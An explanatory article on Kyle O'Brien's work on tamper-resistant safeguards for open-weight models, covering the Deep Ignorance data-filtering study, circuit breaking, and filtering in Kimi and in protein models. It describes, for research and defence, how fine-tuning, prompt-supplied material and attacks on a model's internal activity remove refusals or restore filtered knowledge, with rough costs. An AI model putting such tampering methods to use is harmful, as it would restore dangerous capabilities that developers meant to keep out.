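# Kyle O'Brien on open-weight model safety and tamper-resistant safeguards

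## Why O'Brien wants open models, and why their safeguards must survive modification

Kyle O'Brien is an AI safety researcher who studies how training text shapes what language models know and how they behave. He worked at Microsoft and then at EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains language models and publishes them with their data and code. In summer 2025 he began a fellowship with ERA, an AI safety program in Cambridge, England, through which he met the founders of Geodesic Research, a new non-profit lab in the same city. Geodesic listed him in a funding request as a founding member of technical staff and the leader of its work on alignment pretraining, which means choosing early training data so that a model starts out better behaved. He is also the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data. In 2026 he wrote that this approach is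 not enough by itself.

O'Brien thinks models that anyone can download are worth having. He also thinks their usual safeguards are easy to remove, and that their developers have done far too little about this.

### Weights, training and degrees of openness

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. Training sets the weights. The first stage, pretraining, traditionally takes most of the computing. The model processes a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and its weights are adjusted until it predicts each next word well. Most of the model's knowledge of subjects like chemistry or French comes from this stage. Many developers add midtraining, a shorter run on selected, higher-quality text. The result is a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then trains it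 to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning needs only a small fraction of the data and computing that pretraining needs.

Most people who use Claude or GPT never have access to the weights. They send text to the company's servers and get text back, through a chat window or an API, the paid connection that lets other software use the model. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, calls a model open-weight when anyone can download and run its trained weights, as with Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi. He keeps "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, such as EleutherAI's Pythia. These releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases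 and found that none provided the account of its data that the usual definition of open source requires.

These differences affect researchers' work. When another team planned to run its experiments on gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, O'Brien pointed out that it has no public base model. He asked whether the team worried about feeding ordinary documents to a model that had already gone through post-training.

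### Models to study

O'Brien's case for open models is mostly about safety research, and it is narrower than the one advocates usually make. Mozilla, for example, opens its report with a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little or no commercial market, and with farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. In June 2025 O'Brien said that he would study safeguards "so that the community can continue to benefit from open models". In autumn 2026 he named two benefits to safety researchers outside the big companies in the years before AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically. These researchers can study open models, and they could use them for AI labor if commercial models become hard to get.

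His own lab, Geodesic Research, illustrates the first of these. Its researchers suspect that reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces whatever earns reward, causes much of the misbehavior seen in advanced models. They study whether good dispositions survive this stage if a developer instills them early. To test this, they take a large open-weight base model, put it through their own midtraining and early post-training, and then apply the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use. They mostly work with Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters that they rate about level with OpenAI's o4-mini. They couldn't do this with a hosted model, because the stages they want to change are over by the time a customer sends a first message.

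Open releases also subsidize outside research. In the lab's earlier work, O'Brien and his colleagues pretrained models from scratch, and their budget limited them to simple ones of about 7 billion parameters. They have since largely given up full pretraining, partly because midtraining worked well enough and partly because it let them build on larger, more capable models that someone else had paid to pretrain. The subsidy is large enough that even a lab with access to a national supercomputer would rather not do without it.

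Geodesic also says it stays independent so that its researchers can share every detail of an experiment and publish the resulting models for people inside and outside the companies to examine. The researchers concede that working without inside access is "a genuine challenge".

### AI labor, if access tightens

The argument about labor is more speculative. By autumn 2026 O'Brien had Claude agents running his experiments around the clock, and a researcher who works this way depends on a supplier. He has written a post titled *Reducing the Resource Gap Between Lab and External Safety Researchers*, and in comments on the forum LessWrong he treats this dependence as a planning problem. While his team negotiated for computing power, he wondered whether a contract with a European data center was riskier than one with an American center, and whether outside groups should pay for formal security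 certification so that companies might one day trust them with private models.

In July 2026, Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* described how outsiders could end up with worse access to AI models than the companies' own staff. Companies might never release their best models, or might release them months after their staff get them. They might also place restrictions on the public versions that don't apply to employees, charge too much, or refuse to let outsiders fine-tune. Nardo ranked non-release as the worst of these and thought it plausible, at perhaps 10%, that the generation then arriving would be the last that more or less anyone could buy. Companies have continued to release models publicly since then, so that worst case has not happened.

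Nardo expected restrictions on public models to matter less, having seen no complaints from safety researchers, but several researchers complained in the replies. One called safeguards against hacking "a huge issue" for work on controlling AI systems. A member of the evaluation group METR wrote that the group's measurements of AI research ability would suffer badly if it were permanently subject to the safeguards on Fable, Anthropic's leading public model.

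O'Brien ran into the same safeguards. Fable ran and monitored his training jobs without trouble, but its guardrails flagged ambitious infrastructure work, especially analysis of GPU performance records. He said this was the first time such restrictions might materially affect his safety research.

O'Brien still uses Claude, although he favors open models and has run into Claude's restrictions. He wrote that Claude is "generally so good" that, with limited time, it is less hassle to live with its safeguards. His team has also built a lot of custom tooling around Claude that might not carry over to an open model. His choice weakens the case for open models, at least for now. The remaining argument is that they are worth having as a backup source of labor in case access to closed models gets much worse, and only if they are good enough when that happens.

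### How far open models trail

On current evidence, open models are a few months behind closed ones. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, when it was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

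Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, similar to the capability gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

All of these compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes, and Nardo guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. With Kimi's three months added, an outsider who relies on the best open model is perhaps six to nine months behind a lab employee. If progress speeds up, the same delay will leave outsiders further behind. Nardo illustrates this with one forecasting model's figures for February 2029. The newest AI would multiply the pace of software research 84-fold,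 a three-month-old one 9-fold and a six-month-old one 3.3-fold. Nardo thinks these forecasts overstate the gap for outsiders, but they suggest that open models would fall furthest behind, in relative terms, during the period O'Brien has in mind. Even then, a researcher whose access had been cut off would be far better off with a threefold speedup than with none.

The short lag also has a drawback. If a closed model can do something today that calls for strict safeguards, a downloadable model will probably be able to do it within half a year.

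### What happens to safeguards when the weights are public

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for help with a weapon. On the company's server, a separate program called a classifier can screen the request before the model responds. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse, because post-training taught it to. A second classifier can check the model's answer before it is sent. The company can also keep a record of requests and close an account that keeps trying. O'Brien's requests about chip performance triggered safeguards of this sort and were downgraded from Fable to the weaker Opus.

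Very little of this still works once the weights are released. The classifiers are separate programs on the company's machines, so a person who downloads the model can run it without them. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the model, but it works only for users who choose to switch it on. The company doesn't see the prompts, so it can't spot a pattern of misuse or ban an account. If a serious problem turns up later, the developer can post a corrected version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. A developer can take down a hosted model, and one of Nardo's commenters recalled that Fable was at first up for only a day or so.

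The only safeguard that comes with the weights is the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and further training can remove it. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that when it tested this on its own model, gpt-oss, fine-tuning reduced refusals of harmful requests to about zero. O'Brien commented that admitting this is the first step to a solution. The admission had some added credibility because it came from the developer rather than a critic.

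Refusals are fragile because refusal training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in the weights. A user who removes the refusals can then get that knowledge from the model. Safety researchers call such changes to a model tampering. They treat tamper resistance as a matter of degree, measured by how much effort, data and computing it takes to make a safeguard fail, and refusals have very little of it.

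However, the harm from a model that never refuses depends on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a person could already do with a search engine and a library. OpenAI still released gpt-oss because versions it had deliberately altered to represent the worst case stayed below its threshold for high risk in biology and cybersecurity. The company based its decision on the model's limited capabilities, and refusals played little part.

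### The case for not releasing weights at all

That reasoning no longer applies once a model crosses the threshold, and O'Brien's opponents have their strongest case there. They can say that release is permanent and that no known safeguard reliably holds against someone who has the weights. If a model could seriously help someone planning mass murder, nobody should publish it, whatever the benefits to research.

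Cybersecurity already offers an example of how release can go wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an October 29, 2026 report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned public security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases before the fixes had reached users. By Lambert's timeline, the model had been out since August, so anyone who wanted it had it before the report appeared, and no one could take it back. Defenders had it too, which helps somewhat, but a patch protects only the people who have installed it.

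Opponents of release can also answer the argument from research by proposing that companies let vetted outsiders fine-tune closed models and inspect their internals, without giving everybody the weights. One commenter on Nardo's piece considers access for studying AI about as important as access for using it. The commenter expects companies to get better at providing research access because they will want systems that stay safe even if they cannot fully trust their own employees. This is a good reply, because researchers would have much less need for open weights if such access worked well. However, outside researchers would still depend on permission from the companies whose models they examine, and another commenter thought that access to unreleased models might now need government approval as well.

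In autumn 2026, O'Brien warned open-weight developers that if they fear concern over dangerous capabilities will end their ecosystem, they should invest heavily in tamper-resistant techniques at once. He does not argue that every model should be released, and his warning implies that without such techniques, the case for releasing the most capable models weakens with each generation and perhaps fails. He thus concedes a good deal to critics of open release, but he treats the lack of a robust safeguard as a research problem that someone might still solve.

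Developers keep releasing weights, which is another reason to want that research, even for people who would prefer no release. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and an American ban would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing in China. A safeguard that survived tampering would help, provided the developers who publish weights used it. A few of them have started to fund this research. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines, which had recently released open-weight models of its own, offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in computing credits and listed "Making models safer to open" as the first topic.

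## His 2025 answer: keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In August 2025, O'Brien proposed removing documents about dangerous subjects from the training data before pretraining. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, but a model that never learns a subject has no knowledge of it for an attacker to recover. O'Brien argued that even a model with no refusals left would be of little use to an attacker if it was "deeply ignorant of dangerous knowledge".

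Few people outside the big companies had tested this approach, because a proper test requires pretraining the same model more than once, with and without the suspect documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran such a test in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea. O'Brien led the filtering and pretraining, and Stephen Casper, then at the UK institute, led the work on alternative safeguards and the attacks.

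### Filtering 410 million documents

The team worked on biology, partly because a public test, WMDP-Bio, already existed. Its four-option questions, written by experts, cover biology that stands in for what a bioweapon maker would need to know. The test's makers also supply 24,453 research papers on the same subjects and about 66,000 on general biology. The material is close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in itself, so the team could be open about most of its methods.

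The first stage of the filter is a keyword search. A language model pulled technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from papers in the WMDP-Bio set, and 6,178 terms remained after some pruning. A plain text search then checked every document for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 91.6% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training data. This search needs no AI chips and costs very little.

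The keyword list is also crude. On a labeled test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the documents it should have, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Public health advice about covering your cough, for example, can mention pathogens. So the team trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labeled documents to estimate how likely each flagged document is to be about the forbidden subject. They set it to reject a document at a probability of just over 1%. When they tried a cutoff of 50%, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, which suggests that most of the 8.4% flagged by the keyword list was harmless.

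Running both stages over everything, including the cost of building the classifier, came to 0.83% of the computing needed to train one model.

Most of the experiments compare two filters. The strong filter discards every document that the keyword list flags, which removes 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter is just as strict in pretraining, but in midtraining it keeps flagged documents that the classifier judges harmless, so it removes only 5.0%. Documents cleared by the classifier also replace the removed ones, which keeps the share of science about the same. O'Brien later called this replacement step subtle but important. He said that replacing the removed documents with extra general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless biology knowledge.

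Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Each trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of selected material. The unfiltered model used the same design, settings and amount of text, so differences in knowledge between the models should come from the filter. One run took about five days on 128 GPUs, and the contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000.

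These were not strong models, even for 2025. The unfiltered model scored 53% on WMDP-Bio, against 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size. The team had stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right, and used the rest of the budget for filtering experiments.

### Repairing the test

WMDP-Bio questions have four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but the team found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and all three got at least half right. A filtered model could therefore score fairly well with little knowledge of biology, and its score would understate how much the filter had removed.

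O'Brien developed two fixes. The first drops the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. The second presents each answer separately, measures the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the original questions, since an option like "both A and C" makes no sense by itself.

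Another possible explanation for the filtered models' lower scores was that filtering had removed exam-style text along with the biology, leaving them worse at taking tests. To check, the team trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened to remove the forbidden subject. Both gained about two points on the repaired test and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points, so lack of practice does not explain it.

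### Scores with and without the filter

O'Brien and colleagues report these scores before any tampering. Chance is 25% in the first two rows.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, options not shown | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
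| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

O'Brien summarized the filtered models as "nearly at random chance" on the dangerous biology. That is true when the answer options are hidden but generous for the multiple-choice version, where the unfiltered model beats chance by 18 points and the weakly filtered one by 9, so half of the measurable knowledge remains. Some of that may be test-taking skill that still works after the repair, or ordinary biology that helps with harder questions.

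The general scores hardly change, apart from a small loss on MMLU with the strong filter. The weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA is probably noise, since the paper elsewhere reports a score of 51.9% for the unfiltered model on that test. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plainer account of the project, removing about a tenth of the documents did so little harm that the team became more worried about filtering too little than too much.

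The team built the filter from the same collection of papers that the test's makers used to write the questions, so the filter's definition of forbidden knowledge closely matches the test's. A company would not have this advantage. It would have to draw the line itself, across material that is useful to doctors as well as attackers, which is a problem the paper does not address.

### Trying to put the knowledge back

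In the main test, the team tampered with its filtered models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP papers, which cover the subject the filter had removed. This favored the attacker, because the exam questions came from the same literature. The longest attacks ran for about 10,000 steps, each a small update to the weights, and covered about 300 million tokens.

All the models improved on WMDP-Bio, but the filtered ones still finished below the unfiltered baseline. The team calls filtering tamper-resistant in this sense, which EleutherAI distinguishes from tamper-robust. Nobody on the project expected the filter to hold against unlimited good data, but they hoped it would be enough against people with little of it.

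For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Earlier work had rated this post-training method the best available defense against tampering. It trains the model to change its internal activity on forbidden text while keeping its activity on ordinary text the same. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden.

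Circuit breaking failed quickly once fine-tuning began. A small amount of training on the biology papers brought the score back to the baseline. The forbidden knowledge also came back when the team fine-tuned the protected model on harmless Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models learned nothing about the subject from the same articles. A hospital that adapts a downloaded model to its own paperwork could therefore remove circuit breaking without knowing it, and an attacker could do it on purpose without any biology papers.

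This fits O'Brien's explanation. The circuit-broken model had learned the biology and then learned to garble it, so almost any further training could disturb the garbling, whereas the filtered model had to learn the biology nearly from scratch.

Circuit breaking resisted attacks that put worked examples in the prompt better than filtering did. Attacks on a model's internal activity while it runs were "surprisingly effective" against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not when the answer options were hidden. Models with both defenses did best overall. However, filtered models could still use the biology removed from their training data if someone put it in the prompt, and circuit breaking prevented this only until someone undid the circuit breaking by fine-tuning the model.

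The team also had Claude rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixed the results into midtraining, hoping the filtered models would learn wrong beliefs in place of the missing knowledge. This didn't work, and often raised the filtered models' scores instead. Properly rewritten papers can't teach true biology, so the team suspects the models had picked up enough of the vocabulary to guess better. This is a reason not to read too much into small differences on these tests, even after the repairs.

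### Is 10,000 steps enough?

The attack's 10,000 steps were a lot by the standards of the field. The longest comparable attack that the team found in earlier work ran for 3,000, and most were far shorter. But the full attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Pretraining one of the models took some 15,600 GPU-hours, so the attacker needed roughly 0.2% of the developer's computing time. The team also points out that someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at very little extra cost.

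So O'Brien and his coauthors hope the cost of data will be the obstacle to tampering. The WMDP team reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which is more than 2,000 times the $100 cost of computing.

That factor is too high, because the $200,000 also paid for the test questions and for subjects other than biology. The authors suggest that an attacker might need "tens of thousands of dollars" and expert help, which would still be hundreds of times the cost of the computing. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so much of the work is knowing which ones to choose. But WMDP is a harmless stand-in, and a dangerous collection could be much harder to put together. The authors say nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a collection relates to the damage it does.

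OpenAI's work on gpt-oss gives the data argument some support. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) remarked that assembling some of the biology data for their worst-case version probably took more expertise than a novice has. But they assumed an attacker with technical skill, the ability to collect harmful data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. A $50,000 data bill would not stop that attacker, but it might well stop a lone amateur, who also has the most to gain from a model's help.

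O'Brien's papers don't fully agree on how much the need for data limits attackers. The conference version of the study, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), keeps the passage on data as a likely bottleneck. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues were more doubtful in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (March 2026). They wrote that attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how far the need for training data holds an attacker back. They also thought it unclear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier to misuse.

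That seems the better reading of the evidence. The experiment shows that filtering makes an attack much harder than circuit breaking does. It can't show that filtering makes attacks hard enough, because the team already had the data that an attacker would have to find.

Casper and colleagues also warn in the same paper that results can depend on who runs the attacks. Developers of post-training defenses often report that their models survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other teams attack those defenses, the best last only several hundred steps. The *Deep Ignorance* team's 10,000-step result also comes from attacks on its own models, although it released them and invited others to try stronger attacks.

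### Anthropic's result and OpenAI's

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and pretrained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities.

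Anthropic reports this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the margin above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The drop is under three points, in a model that had little of this knowledge to begin with. Calculated the same way on the full, unrepaired WMDP-Bio, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed between 42% and 46% of the margin. The two studies differ too much in subject and models for a close comparison, but the effects are in the same direction and roughly the same size.

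Chen and colleagues also found it hard to choose a good filter. Their most accurate classifier on sample documents was a large Claude model with written instructions. It cost too much to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on a smaller classifier's choices. With that check, filtering no longer lowered scores on the dangerous questions, which rose slightly instead. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they had used to compare classifiers. Their study supports O'Brien's claim that filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, but it does not test his claim that the knowledge stays out, because they left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

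OpenAI's attempt at filtering had a discouraging result. According to the gpt-oss model card, the company screened the pretraining text for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performed about as well on general tests but whose biology data had not been cut this way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology once both models had stopped refusing. It didn't, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

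This is weaker evidence against O'Brien than it sounds. The comparison tests the effect of halving the biology data, and half the biology in trillions of tokens is still a lot. A model that would have seen a fact a hundred times can presumably learn it from fifty. The *Deep Ignorance* filter, by contrast, was designed to remove every document on its subject, and probably caught nearly all of them. OpenAI also didn't train a matched pair of models, so other differences between gpt-oss and o4-mini could have hidden an effect.

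The GPT-4o filter is harder to reconcile with O'Brien's proposal, since it was meant to remove hazardous material outright and gpt-oss still did well on biology. But OpenAI hasn't published how much text the filter removed or what kind. The filter may have missed most of the relevant documents, or a large model may have inferred much of the missing material from the rest. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and the two explanations have very different implications for the proposal.

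O'Brien made much the same complaint at the time. He was pleased that Anthropic's team had reached the same broad conclusion by different methods, found OpenAI's result hard to reconcile with either study, and called for more public and "fully transparent" research on pretraining. Above all, he wanted scaling laws for filtering, measurements of how its effect changes as models get bigger and train on more text. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need much stricter filters. A filter that works at 6.9 billion parameters might leave a model a hundred times that size with nearly as much dangerous knowledge as an unfiltered one.

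In 2026 he wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic had both wanted to run this study but lacked the computing power. He hoped to run it that year, though perhaps only in the second half, and said he would be "over the moon" if Anthropic had already done it and would publish the results. The study requires pretraining many models at several sizes, and Geodesic has largely given up pretraining from scratch, so a group with a bigger budget may have to run it.

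## Where filtering fails, and how O'Brien revised his view in 2026

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but not what a user pastes into the prompt or what a search tool returns. The *Deep Ignorance* team suspected this weakness and built a test to measure it.

### An open-book exam

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers in the WMDP collection, one per abstract. An expert should be able to answer each question from memory, while a non-expert should find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The team then gave each model the questions twice, with and without the abstract in the prompt.

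When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking failed to answer correctly even when given the answer. When the team combined two attacks, fine-tuning the models and supplying the abstracts, none of the defenses worked.

The exam sets a low bar, because a non-expert with the abstract could pass it too. It shows that a filtered model can still understand what it reads about biology, but it doesn't show that the model can plan anything with that information. The paper even describes this ability as useful for closed models, because a company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts. Once the weights are public, though, users can connect the model to any material they like.

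In 2025, O'Brien and his coauthors also had a reason not to worry much. They argued in a footnote that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, the model probably offers "limited uplift", since a person could use the same tool without the model. O'Brien has since said that he took a similar view of fine-tuning, because someone who had already collected the right papers could just read them.

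That reasoning treats a model as a source of facts, and O'Brien dropped it because of his own experience. He knows how to code, yet in autumn 2026 he was getting "tremendous uplift" from the Claude agents that run his experiments. He and his colleagues spend about an hour writing a detailed plan, and the agents then do much of the work. He could look up most of the same information, but he would still have to do the work himself. An attacker with a folder of papers but little skill or time could get the same kind of help. A good filter leaves a model's general ability intact, including its ability to provide this help.

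The argument is strongest for hacking, where an agent can write code, run it and see whether it worked. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work, and O'Brien's experience with training runs is weak evidence of how much an agent would help there.

### "A too rosy picture"

O'Brien set out his new view in a short LessWrong post in autumn 2026. The post dates from October at the latest, because a reply in the thread describes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights as due "next month", and Moonshot had promised them by November 4.

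O'Brien claimed that "Data filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety". Attackers can supply the missing material through fine-tuning or in the prompt. He accepted that aggressive filtering may work for a time but expected it to fail as models improve. A robust safeguard would have to stop a model from learning the filtered subject later or reasoning about it in context, and he thought the science needed to build one was missing.

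O'Brien worried that his own paper had "painted a too rosy picture" of filtering. He thought the team had written as defenders showing off what filtering can do, when they should have written as attackers and concluded that filtering prevents learning but is not enough against someone who has the weights. He blamed the argument about uplift on poor forecasting and on thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025.

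This is fair about the emphasis, but the team had not hidden anything. The paper's abstract reported that filtered models can use dangerous information from the prompt, and O'Brien's own summary in August 2025 mentioned the combined attack that beat every defense. A careful reader could have reached his 2026 conclusion a year earlier, though a developer who read only the title, with its phrase "tamper-resistant safeguards", would have been more reassured.

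O'Brien also worried that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He wrote that open-weight developers are "only now barely investing" in the simplest measure and seem to have neglected research on better ones.

O'Brien hoped to write a full post soon, using the episode as a case study in how well-meant safety research can do net harm. As of November 17, the post was not among his posts on LessWrong.

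Those posts do include another filtering study, which he wrote with colleagues at Geodesic and Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. They pretrained language models without text about how an AI might subvert the people overseeing it. The models knew much less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. Here the worry is the model's own behavior, so the main objection in his autumn post has less force unless someone gives the model the missing documents.

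An Anthropic researcher made a similar distinction in another online discussion in 2026. The researcher expected filtering against misuse to become brittle as models get better at doing their own research, and preferred classifiers. But they would not rule out filtering papers on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. O'Brien replied that people should see more evidence, including how much related knowledge Anthropic's filter had removed, before changing their minds either way. His autumn post is closer to the researcher's position than that reply was.

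### Kimi K3.1 Pro

One reader of the autumn post argued that O'Brien's concern was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release poor models under the name of a better one. O'Brien replied by citing Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks while trying to keep general coding skill. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. The model's predecessor scored only 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

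The measures removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. They look more effective when judged by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%, and the tasks the model can no longer do may be the hardest and most dangerous ones. But anyone who downloads the model still gets a far more capable hacking tool than the previous Kimi. O'Brien called the results "pretty weak" and noted that this wasn't what made the headline. The scores also don't measure how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost skill.

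Moonshot told Baptista that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest aim, because the strongest closed models are protected by classifiers and account bans, so an open model can stay below the frontier and still give everyone capabilities that other companies restrict. The gap between open models and the frontier has also been shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found that on cyber tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

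O'Brien was more hopeful in 2025, when he wanted to find out how well a developer could filter out offensive cyber knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering. He thought this might be difficult, but he had thought the same about biology.

Kimi is a discouraging case, though it is only one company's filter. Hacking overlaps a great deal with programming because most security flaws are programming mistakes, and a model that is good at finding mistakes will find many of them. Moonshot argues that open models help organizations inspect and secure their own software. That work takes much of the knowledge an attacker needs, so a company that wants its model to help with defense will find it hard to remove the model's usefulness for attacks.

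Someone replying to O'Brien agreed that the model Moonshot was demonstrating mattered, but predicted that Moonshot would publish the weights of a weaker one. They also scoffed at his remark that Kimi matched Anthropic's Fable on benchmarks. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, Kimi was about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026). The weights Moonshot later published topped Raschka's comparison of open models, so the prediction that the release would be inconsequential looks wrong.

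### Working out what the filter removed

Readers of O'Brien's 2025 announcement had raised a different problem: a model that has never seen a text about bombs may still know enough physics and chemistry to work out how to make one, especially if the user describes what the device should do without calling it a bomb. The remaining text also contains fragments of the missing subject, in news reports, novels and accounts of ordinary experiments. If a capable model can combine these fragments, a developer could stop it only by removing basic science from the training data or weakening the model's reasoning, and few people would want the resulting model. Another reader said that if a model can be kept ignorant this easily, it can't be very smart.

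The *Deep Ignorance* experiments don't settle this. They used small base models and single questions, so the models had little chance to work anything out. Some of the questions are also about what researchers observed in a particular experiment, which even a very capable model can't reliably work out by reasoning alone.

The objection is therefore stronger when the dangerous knowledge follows from general principles than when it consists of laboratory findings. It is strongest for software, because an attacker can often give the model the program itself, and a good enough programmer can find flaws by reading it. Kimi's 81% fits this explanation, although a filter that missed many documents could produce the same score.

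The commenter who raised the problem conceded in 2025 that language models had so far been bad at this sort of invention, but that is much less reassuring in late 2026.

### Filtered models of DNA and proteins

Another reader, who had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers, asked O'Brien which companies were treating it as a robust solution. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues had found that several developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they tested the effect. OpenAI based its release of gpt-oss on tests of what altered versions could do, and Moonshot reported reducing hacking ability, not eliminating it. There is little evidence for O'Brien's worry that makers of language models treat filtering as a robust solution.

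Biological models train on DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and researchers use them for tasks such as predicting whether a mutation will damage a protein. Many of these models have open weights. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) called filtering the "de facto mitigation of choice" for DNA models. Evo 2's developers, for example, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of its training data.

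*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes BioRiskEval, a 2025 collaboration that included Scale AI, Princeton and the Center for AI Safety and tested how well such filtering works. The team measured how well models handle viral sequences and predict virulence and the effects of mutations. Fine-tuning quickly recovered the excluded knowledge in some cases, according to Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. The team also found that a filtered model may already contain worrying signals, which a simple formula fitted to its internal activity could bring out without changing the weights.

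Black and colleagues likewise improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes. But they didn't know how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability they had restored.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from AISI, Oxford and other institutions made that comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They pretrained filtered and unfiltered models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all using the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model. The broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries in the database. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%.

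In one test, the models had to fill in hidden parts of a protein. The broad filter made models of every size worse at this for viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. At 650 million parameters, the narrow filter reduced performance on viral proteins by nearly two-thirds as much as the broad filter did, while removing about a fortieth as many entries.

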